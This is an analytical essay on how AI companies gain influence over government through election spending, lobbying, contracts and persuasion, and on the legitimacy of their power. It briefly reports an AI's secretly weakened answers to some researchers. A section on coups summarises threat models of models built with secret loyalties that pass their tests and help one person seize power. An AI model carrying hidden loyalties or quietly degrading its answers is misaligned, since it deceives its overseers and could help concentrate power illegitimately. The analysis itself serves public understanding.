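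## How AI companies gain influence over government, and what government can still do

A government that no longer needed its citizens' work would still need revenue, weapons and expert advice, and AI companies could supply much of each. The companies would hold some of the leverage citizens had lost. They already seek influence by lobbying and spending on elections, and they build systems that are becoming very good at persuasion. Governments can still make laws, cancel contracts and force companies to hand over documents.

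### Money in the 2026 midterms

American law limits how much a person may give to a candidate's campaign, but not how much a super PAC may spend on advertising for or against a candidate, as long as it doesn't coordinate with the campaign. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit connected to it on condition that the nonprofit did not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

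NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single contest in New York City. In that race, Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June.

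Bores lost even though more AI money was spent for him than against him. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Leading the Future could claim to have punished a regulator, but OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give a further $25 million. AI researchers are among the hardest employees to replace, and they used that leverage on their own employer.

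Sledge calculates that only 5% of both networks' direct spending then went to contested general-election races. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

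Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of the 48 were in safe seats, so the win rate is weak evidence of what the money achieved. In a close race in South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4 million and $5 million to help Darline Graham keep a Senate seat, but she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

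Some accounts of the election overstate the AI industry's losses by combining them with the cryptocurrency industry's. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the losing money went to crypto's failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. White's race-by-race figures suggest that AI groups supplied only about $7 million of the losing money.

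Elon Musk spent over $445 million, far more than either AI network, though he has many interests besides AI. About half went to Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Democrats also won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

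Lobbying attracts less attention than elections and costs much less. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news arm of the government watchdog POGO, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $7.5 million lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Their own filings total $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains that the companies use different legal definitions of lobbying. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

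Anthropic lobbied on export controls, children's online safety and a bill to make data centres pay electricity costs that now fall on households. OpenAI sought protection from antitrust law so that competitors could share information. The two companies' reported lobbying spending was about 14 cents per $1,000 of revenue that quarter. Spending a hundred times as much would still take only about 1.4% of their revenue.

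### Whether money buys policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page checked which of 1,779 policy changes the US government adopted, using changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four fifths supported. Support among average citizens made almost no difference once Gilens and Page had allowed for the views of the affluent and of organised interest groups.

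Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the affluent and the middle class agreed on about 90% of those policies. On the 185 where majorities of the two groups disagreed, the affluent won 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. That is a small advantage, but the comparison doesn't cover proposals that pollsters never asked about. Gilens and Page measured the views of people at the 90th percentile of income, who are more likely to be professionals such as dentists than chief executives. Neither study shows how much a trillion-dollar company can get from government.

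Direct studies have mostly not found that donations change legislators' votes, but donations do seem to help donors get meetings. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an activist group that asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting, and randomly chose which offices to tell that the attendees were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when their office had been told.

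Access to government is most useful to those who want to prevent change. A federal law must pass the House and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes, and then survive a possible veto. A company that persuades 41 senators can stop a bill that most voters want. NDTV Profit reports that after the election, Leading the Future's spokesman reminded advocates of regulation that they would need 60 votes.

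But political donations don't guarantee favorable policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then backed the kind of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than AI money on AI policy. That may last only as long as voters care about AI, and the companies will still have lobbyists in Washington if voters lose interest.

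### When growth depends on AI investment

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business would have a privileged position in government even if it never hired a lobbyist. Private firms decide where to build, how many people to hire and how much to invest, and voters blame politicians when those decisions go badly. A government can forbid a firm to do something, but it can't easily order one to invest, so officials try to keep firms confident. Political scientists call this influence structural power. For example, a finance minister who expects a safety rule to frighten investors may drop it before any company has complained.

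AI investment had become important to the American economy by 2025. Jason Furman calculated that spending on software and information-processing equipment accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of that year, although it made up only about 4% of output. The 92% figure overstates the spending's contribution, because firms import much of the equipment and imports don't count towards American output. The stock market also relies on AI. Nvidia's market value rose from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to about $6 trillion in October 2026.

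If a new law halved Nvidia's share price and Americans owned all the shares, they would lose $3 trillion. Economists estimate that households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of stock market wealth they lose, so spending would fall by about $90 billion, or 0.3% of output. A president could survive that politically, but it would be much harder if other technology shares also fell and companies stopped building data centres, because the economy would lose investment as well as consumer spending.

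In late October, progressive members of the House responded to the chance of a crash by introducing a resolution against any bailout of AI companies, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Nobody had proposed a bailout, but the members evidently expected the next government to face pressure to offer one.

Structural power doesn't always prevail. Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) that business does best on subjects voters ignore. Voters now pay attention to data centres, and in November 43 cities voted to restrict them. A finished data centre also employs few people, so a town loses less by refusing one than by refusing a car factory. Structural power belongs mostly to whoever pays for the buildings. Amazon has it because it could cancel a data centre, but Anthropic has less because it mainly rents space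 in other companies' data centres.

A company also loses leverage once it has built something it can't move. Before construction, a governor has to compete with other states by offering tax breaks, but afterwards he can raise the tax. Foreign oil companies lost leverage this way in the 1970s, when governments took over wells the companies had paid to drill. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that AI's need for computing has concentrated capital and increased investment in fixed assets, strengthening the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture (getting regulators to serve the industry they oversee). A company with $100 billion of buildings in one country could lose a great deal under the country's next government, so it has more reason to try to influence that government.

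### Government as a customer

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Civilian agencies also buy AI services, often at very low introductory prices. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered a revamp of America.gov so that people can look for government services through an AI chatbot, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

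A government becomes dependent on an AI company when it can no longer easily do its work without the company's system. Suppose a benefits office has 400 caseworkers and an AI system that helps them. If the supplier raises its price by half, the office can cancel the subscription and work more slowly. But if the office has replaced 350 of the caseworkers with the system, it has to pay the higher price until it can find another supplier or train new staff. If the supplier asks the minister to oppose a tax during that time, the minister has reason to listen.

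In early 2026, the Defense Department tested its independence from an AI supplier. Anthropic's contract barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted suppliers to allow every lawful use, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

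Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation of Anthropic as a risk.

Each side had less power over the other than it might have seemed. The government could replace Anthropic because it had other suppliers, but it gave the military six months to stop using Claude, and the National Security Agency was using Mythos that same spring. Anthropic lost its largest potential customer, yet its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. Anthropic was refusing to help an elected government watch its own people, but it was also claiming a say in how that government fights, which voters had never given it.

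### Persuasion

A developer could also influence government by changing what voters think. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are a stronger test of persuasion than opinions reported in a survey because donating costs money.

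An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and another team, published in *Science* in December 2025, helps explain how AI models persuade people. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Special training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. Models persuaded people mainly by presenting many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. The researchers estimated that a model using every technique could shift opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

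These people were paid to talk about politics with a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to get voters' attention first, and most voters don't want to talk to campaigns. Opposing campaigns can also rent equally persuasive models, whose effects might cancel out. An AI developer is better placed than a campaign to persuade voters because millions of people already ask its chatbot for advice.

Kamala Harris would have won the 2024 presidential election if about 115,000 Trump voters in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had voted for her instead. If 5 million people in those states regularly discussed politics with one chatbot, it would need to change the votes of about one in 43 of them to shift that many votes. There is no evidence that any developer has tried this. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in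 reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed almost at once, but they would have had more trouble noticing a slight slant in answers about taxes.

### The White House Accord

At a state dinner for China's president in late September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they talked about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other executives before they had lunch with Trump on 29 September. Gold (2026) first reported this in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico's sources also called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect, though two of them said that Huang and administration officials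 helped with the text.

The result was the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, including whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or hack into systems without permission;
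- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports.

These measures are sensible, and similar ones are routine in banking. But the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of supervision. The accord also doesn't say what an auditor must test. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch but didn't sign, apparently without consequence. However, the signatories accepted that governments might later write the measures into law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

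On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027. On 3 December its officials met the AI accord's signatories and agreed on dates. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor. The companies are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

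It's hard to tell from the accord how much influence the companies have. An industry that drafts its own rules at the president's table clearly has unusual access. But the companies may also have promised more than this administration would have asked of them, since Trump had publicly dismissed the need for guardrails. Citizens would lose more if the accord took the place of a law. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release, and the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the accord as a move towards letting companies police themselves instead.

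### What governments can still do

Governments still have powers that no company has. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has used civil subpoenas to demand information from Anthropic and OpenAI. Infobae reports that the subpoenas cover safety incidents and privacy policies. Companies can lobby the FTC to drop its investigation, but they can be taken to court if they ignore a subpoena. The investigation depends more on the president's goodwill than it once would have, because Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in 2025.

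Congress can issue its own subpoenas. Miller and colleagues report that members of the incoming Democratic majority have promised to do so, and that Senator Ed Markey suggested technology executives would face many. Democrats can hold hearings without Trump's agreement, but they would need many Republican votes to pass a law over his veto.

Export controls are faster. The June order that made Anthropic switch off two models took effect within hours. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Nvidia had to comply, but the government gave way after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person. By August it had agreed to license the sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue, which gave it a financial interest in sales it was supposed to be restricting.

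The European Union can now fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the AI Act. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, that would be about $2 billion. A company could treat the fine as a business cost, but the EU can also order it to withdraw a model from a market of about 450 million people. European officials have to consider how the US government would respond. When they fined Google nearly €3 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, Trump threatened the EU with trade measures.

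The state is much stronger than any AI company whenever officials agree on what they want. Companies gain influence mainly by weakening that agreement. They do this by persuading some officials, making others fear slower economic growth, and offering services that people don't want to give up.

### Seizing power

In the extreme case, a small group would replace the government rather than influence it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three dangers, all of which would require AI far more capable than today's. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, and so not need the cooperation that strikers and officials refused to give Wolfgang Kapp during his 1920 coup attempt in Germany. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into a model, which would pass its tests and later help that person when the army used it. Or a few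 people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a takeover.

Forethought considers heads of state and military officers as dangerous as company executives. An executive may be best placed to give a model a secret loyalty, but a president already commands an army and could insist that its robots follow his orders even when they are illegal. Putting all advanced AI under one government project could therefore make a coup easier. Forethought recommends instead that governments buy military AI from several companies, that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and that no one person control enough military AI to stage one. Buying from several companies seems achievable even in an arms race, because it also protects an army against a faulty product.

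### What checked earlier companies

The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman compared the AI industry with the Gilded Age in *Prospect* in November 2026. In the late nineteenth century, an American farmer with only one railroad nearby had to pay whatever it charged, often more than a customer with a choice of two lines paid for a longer journey. Railroads also gave legislators free travel, and in the Crédit Mobilier scandal of 1872 the public learned that members of Congress had received cheap shares in a company that was profiting from a federally subsidised line.

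Farmers organised and won state laws that limited railroad prices. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that states couldn't regulate traffic that crossed their borders, Congress created a federal regulator. The courts weakened it, and it didn't gain effective power to cap prices until 1906, more than thirty years after the first state laws.

Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining at its height. Congress passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890, but the Supreme Court didn't break the company up until 1911. In between, the journalist Ida Tarbell spent years documenting how it had crushed its rivals, using court records and interviews with a senior executive. The break-up reduced the company's control of the market, but John D. Rockefeller, its largest shareholder, kept his shares in the 34 successor companies, and their rising prices made him richer than before.

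The British East India Company collected taxes in Bengal from 1765, and by 1803 it had an army of about 200,000 men. Many members of Parliament owned its shares. Parliament began to control the company only after the company ran short of money in 1772 and asked for a loan. Ministers lent it £1.4 million and in return imposed a law on how it governed. A government board supervised it from 1784, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a huge rebellion in India. None of these reforms gave Indians a vote. A government that rescued a failing AI company could set conditions too, but to benefit the public it would have to decide on them before the company asked for money.

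## When private power of this kind is illegitimate

The East India Company collected Bengal's taxes under a grant from the Mughal emperor, so its power there was lawful, but the people who paid the taxes had no say in the grant and no way to end it. Frontier AI developers collect no taxes and command no armies. They sell a service, and a company that sells a good service does not normally need the public's permission to grow rich, so anyone who thinks AI companies are an exception has to explain why.

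### Why business success might need approval

A baker who opens a better shop may put the baker across the street out of business, but few people think the town should vote on it. The customers chose freely, the loser can find other work, and nobody has to take orders from the winner. Philosophers who want more public control of business mostly describe cases in which one of these conditions no longer holds.

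In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson says that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. She calls it private when the people who must obey have no say in it. Many American workplaces fit her description, because an employer there can dismiss a worker for almost any reason, including what she does at the weekend. Anderson argues that being free to quit doesn't change this, since Italians could emigrate under Mussolini and he was still a dictator. The economist Tyler Cowen, responding in the same book, thinks competition for workers restrains employers more than she allows.

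Anderson's argument applies easily to an AI developer's own staff. It applies less well to customers, who have to follow the developer's usage rules but can often switch to a rival the same day. It doesn't apply to the invoice clerk, because she never took orders from the company whose product replaced her.

Joshua Cohen and Thomas Christiano make an argument that does cover her. In *The Economic Basis of Deliberative Democracy* (1989), Cohen argues that private control of investment limits what voters can decide, because a government that depends on investors has to keep them satisfied before it can do much for anyone else. Lindblom had described this influence as a fact about politics, and Christiano's *The Uneasy Relationship between Democracy and Capital* (2010) explains why it might be wrong. Citizens are supposed to choose their society's aims as equals, and owners who use their property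 to frustrate those aims have more say than other citizens.

Suppose a legislature puts a 5% levy on AI sales to retrain clerks. A developer with a 4% profit margin would have to raise its prices or leave, and it would be unfair to accuse it of defying the voters. A developer with a 30% margin could pay the levy and still make a profit, so if it cancelled a data centre to get the levy repealed, it would be using its wealth to overrule the legislature. Outsiders would often struggle to tell these cases apart because the legislature has to guess at the company's costs.

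Philip Pettit thinks a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with her. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes a slave whose kind master may never give a harsh order but could, so the slave depends on his goodwill. Pettit calls this domination. The researchers whose requests to Claude Fable 5 could receive secretly weakened answers last June were in a very mild version of this position. Anthropic's apology gave them no control over what the company did next.

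Thomas Simpson objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of citizens could always gang up on anyone, so nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. Pettit's idea is still useful if domination is a matter of degree, depending on how easily someone can abuse a power and whether they would be held accountable. A developer with many good rivals then dominates hardly anyone, while the sole supplier to a hospital that can't switch dominates it a great deal.

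Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on computing, argues that technology companies can govern people without giving orders, because their systems determine what people can see, say and do online. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* he asks what this power does, how it is used and whether the right people hold it. A company could therefore make wise decisions fairly and still lack the right to make them. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) he argues that those who govern this way owe explanations to the whole community, not only to individuals such as a rejected job applicant, because people can't authorise or limit a power they don't understand.

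### A decision to replace most workers

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines its goal as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Suppose the company's directors approve a training run meant to produce such a system. The legitimacy of that decision can be judged by whether it was authorised, whether the directors are accountable for it, whether it respects political equality and whether people can contest it.

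No legislature has authorised AI companies to exercise this power. A drug company needs permission to sell a new medicine, but under American law a developer needs no permission to train a model that might end millions of jobs. The developer's directors have only the general freedom that the law gives every business.

OpenAI is partly accountable. Its directors can dismiss the chief executive, and investors can sue if the company misleads them. A California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to disclose safety measures and report incidents (Fortune, 2026). But none of this requires OpenAI to explain how the system would affect employment, or lets the people who lose their jobs remove those responsible.

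Political equality fails most clearly, since fewer than a dozen directors make the decision and most adults have no vote. Some people are better able to contest the decision than others. An employee who thinks the model is dangerous has some legal protection under SB 53's whistleblower provisions. The clerk can at most challenge her own employer. In Germany, for example, larger employers must negotiate with elected works councils over compensation for mass layoffs, but a works council at an insurance company has no standing to object to a training run in California.

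OpenAI could answer that its directors don't decide the clerk's future, because Google or Alibaba would build a similar system if OpenAI stopped. That is a good reason not to blame OpenAI alone. But every developer can say the same, so most workers could lose their jobs without anyone having decided that they should. Only governments, probably several acting together, could choose a different outcome.

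### The case for leaving it to the companies

Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of this kind of success in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to see Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends the season $250,000 richer. Every fan paid willingly, so Nozick thought the result was just. An employer who buys an AI subscription also pays willingly. A clerk replaced by the AI loses her job, but she had no right to her employer's money, and a right to veto the purchase would also have let candle-makers block the electric light.

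But Chamberlain's fans only made him rich. They didn't and couldn't give him power over people who had stayed at home. The clerk can accept that she has no veto and still ask for an equal vote on the rules that let employers replace her and on what employers or developers owe her afterwards, as candle-makers could reasonably have done in their own case.

Nozick's one limit on property was that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. But he thought a chemist who invents a cure may refuse to sell it, because the sick are no worse off than if he had never invented it. AI developers look more like the chemist. Nozick also excluded losses from ordinary competition, so his limit gives the clerk little help. His argument is weaker against writers, because the developers used their work to build the product.

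The legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, uses the dispute over that writing to question whether law can control AI at all. Courts can settle whether copying the internet to train models is lawful, as companies say, or theft, as many authors say. Veitch thinks no court can settle disputes over AI systems that act on their own, because a system isn't a legal person and can't be meaningfully punished. He argues that the law first helps the companies grow and then leaves nobody who can be held responsible.

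His conclusion seems too strong, because courts can hold the owner responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled about fares. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion after a judge found that it had built a library partly from pirated books, although he also ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. But both remedies came after the harm, and the settlement gave authors no say over the next model.

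Property rights justify these companies' power less than they appear to, because legislatures decide what owners may do. A drug company owns its factory but still needs permission to sell what it makes there. Statutes are the only reason shareholders don't have to pay a bankrupt company's debts. A legislature that grants such advantages can attach conditions to them, although it should compensate owners if it takes the company.

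The most serious defence of this power is that elected governments can regulate AI whenever they like, so when they leave decisions to the companies, they are delegating them. There is some evidence for this. Donald Trump promised in his 2024 campaign to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, and did so on his first day in office. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, deliberately leaving the states free to act. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws.

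Still, it is hard to read Congress's silence as permission. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration its powers, it named the agency, set its task and gave courts a law to check its actions against. A missing law may mean that members approve, that they can't agree or that they haven't thought about it. In August, Fortune reported that members were stuck on whether states should be able to regulate AI at all. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden some state laws, and Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. When Congress was considering the ten-year ban, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports complained in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* that Congress had "long abdicated its responsibility" to protect consumers and now wanted to stop the states from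 protecting them. Amodei opposed the ban too, according to Fortune.

Companies also can't fairly treat the absence of a law as permission if their own lobbying helped to prevent one. But if Congress held hearings on replacing workers with AI and then voted openly to let developers proceed, the authorisation condition would be met, at least for the United States, even if critics still disliked the result.

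Some defenders of private control accept that AI companies have worrying power but think public control would be worse, because a government already has police, prisons and an army. Anthropic could refuse to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans partly because the government didn't own the company. This is a strong objection to a government monopoly but a much weaker one to licensing, since governments license banks and airlines without running them.

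### Public ownership of AI development

A publicly owned developer could slow down without worrying about its share price, publish research that a company would keep secret, and pay its profits into the treasury. Legislators could question its director and cut its budget. Voters could decide, through their legislators, whether it should try to replace most workers, and that decision would meet all four conditions better than one made by OpenAI's directors.

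The history of nuclear energy in the United States shows what might go wrong if a government built AI itself. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and gave it a near monopoly over nuclear technology. The commission worked in great secrecy and later both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought these two jobs conflicted, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and split the jobs between separate agencies. A ministry that built AI and relied on it for revenue would have the same conflict.

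A government can also own part of a company without controlling it. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of the chip maker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The public may profit from the shares but has gained little say over what Intel does.

Competing with private developers may be the better use of public money. Franklin Roosevelt wanted the electricity prices of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which his government set up in 1933, to serve as a yardstick for judging private utilities. Switzerland has built something similar for AI on a small scale. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with public parameters and documented training data. It was well behind the leading models, but a public model doesn't have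 to be the best to process invoices cheaply or help a regulator check a company's claims. Such a model would give citizens an alternative supplier but no say over what the frontier companies build.

### Who can remove whom

The companies have different answers to the question of who controls their leaders.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could change that arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust with no financial stake chooses up to a majority, and shareholders choose the rest | A large supermajority of shareholders, without the trustees' consent |
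| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors | The Foundation, under the eye of two state attorneys general |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who has about 60% of the votes | Zuckerberg |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet | Page and Brin |

The table's row for Anthropic is based on the company's 2023 description of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. They own no shares, so they can put safety before profit without losing money, which would be harder for shareholders. A supermajority of shareholders could still take away their power. The public can neither appoint nor dismiss trustees, so the Trust protects Anthropic's mission from investors without making the company answer to citizens.

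OpenAI's non-profit has already tried to use its power. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the employees had more leverage because OpenAI would have been worth little without them.

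When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the new operating company. Most of the same people sat on both boards, which makes it seem less likely that one would discipline the other. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, both elected officials, reviewed the plan and obtained safety commitments before letting it go ahead. They can go to court if the Foundation abandons its charitable purpose. Of all these arrangements, their oversight comes closest to public accountability, though it leaves out ChatGPT users outside those two states.

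Zuckerberg's control rests on special shares with ten votes each. He owns roughly an eighth of Meta but can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Page and Brin hold similar shares, although neither has been an executive of Alphabet since 2019. Founder control can protect a company from investors who want quick profits, but it also means that no one inside Meta can remove Zuckerberg if he makes a terrible decision about AI.

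### Rules the companies write for themselves

Anthropic has tried to build limits on power into its product. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. Claude is supposed to consider whether people gained power through a fair process, whether elections, courts and the press can check them, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation dictators have needed in the past.

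These tests would identify a coup or a rigged election as illegitimate. They fit lawful business power less well, because Anthropic lists building better products among the fair ways to gain power. A developer that replaced most workers by selling excellent software would meet that standard, and Claude would have to judge whether elections and courts could still check the developer. Anthropic also writes the constitution, trains Claude on it and can revise it. Anthropic says its final authority over Claude comes from current laws and norms that make it responsible for the model, not from any special wisdom, but those laws were not written with such systems in mind.

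Some companies have asked the public to help write the rules for their chatbots. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at mathematics and general knowledge. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability, to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

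In 2023 OpenAI awarded ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI, but said the results would not bind it for the time being. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people from many countries to judge its models' answers and changed some of its rules as a result. These exercises produced useful advice at modest cost. But OpenAI chose the questions, and it did not ask participants in either exercise whether it should build systems to replace them. A citizens' assembly on that question would be more interesting, especially if a government had promised to hold a vote on the assembly's proposals.

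### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause training if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

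Anthropic had a serious argument for the change. If a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, it loses its influence, and the most capable models come from companies that take fewer precautions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. The company also announced the change and gave its reasons. It had made the pledge voluntarily in 2023, and a board that could never revise an old policy couldn't learn from experience.

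But the pledge had been Anthropic's most important limit on itself, and a few people could remove it. Under the old policy, the board could approve changes after consulting the Trust, whose trustees could not veto them. Customers and employees who had relied on the promise had no vote. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a changed safety framework within 30 days and justify the change, which fits Lazar's duty to explain, but the law gives no outsider the power to reject the justification.

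Competition made Anthropic's pledge to pause hard to keep. A law could have removed the pressure from American rivals by requiring every American developer to pause under the same conditions, but Chinese developers could still have continued, so even a law might have needed an agreement with China. Anthropic's change to the pledge is therefore better evidence about voluntary promises than about the company's character. A company that keeps a costly promise while its rivals do not can lose its business, and directors who foresee this will probably change the promise before that happens.

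### Gates on self-regulation

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made a similar complaint about the whole industry last August. He told the *New York Times* that AI companies had ignored milestones they once said would justify more caution, according to the version in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He said executives worried about AI in private but discouraged each other from admitting it because they were trying to raise "the next trillion dollars". He said he was dumbfounded by the kind of voluntary measures the White House and the industry were developing. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he said. "No, thanks!" The companies signed the White House Accord about a month later.

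Gates concedes that he is a flawed messenger, since a federal court found in 2000 that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he ran the company. That history gives him some expertise. He thinks companies are responding to market incentives that may conflict with what is good for society. He wants mandatory reviews of any AI system that people could use to design a pandemic pathogen.

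Bill Gates returned to the subject in an interview *The Economist* published on 3 December. He said history would be "stunned" by how much power Amodei, Altman and Musk hold, according to Hindustan Times' *‘History will be stunned’*. "Individual companies are no longer in a position that they can moderate this thing," he added. Business Today's *Bill Gates warns Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei* reports that he also described a culture of impunity among technology executives and wanted the government to reassert its authority. Asked whether he would get rid of AI if he could, he called the choice "a dilemma", because AI could also help cure cancer and prevent children's deaths.

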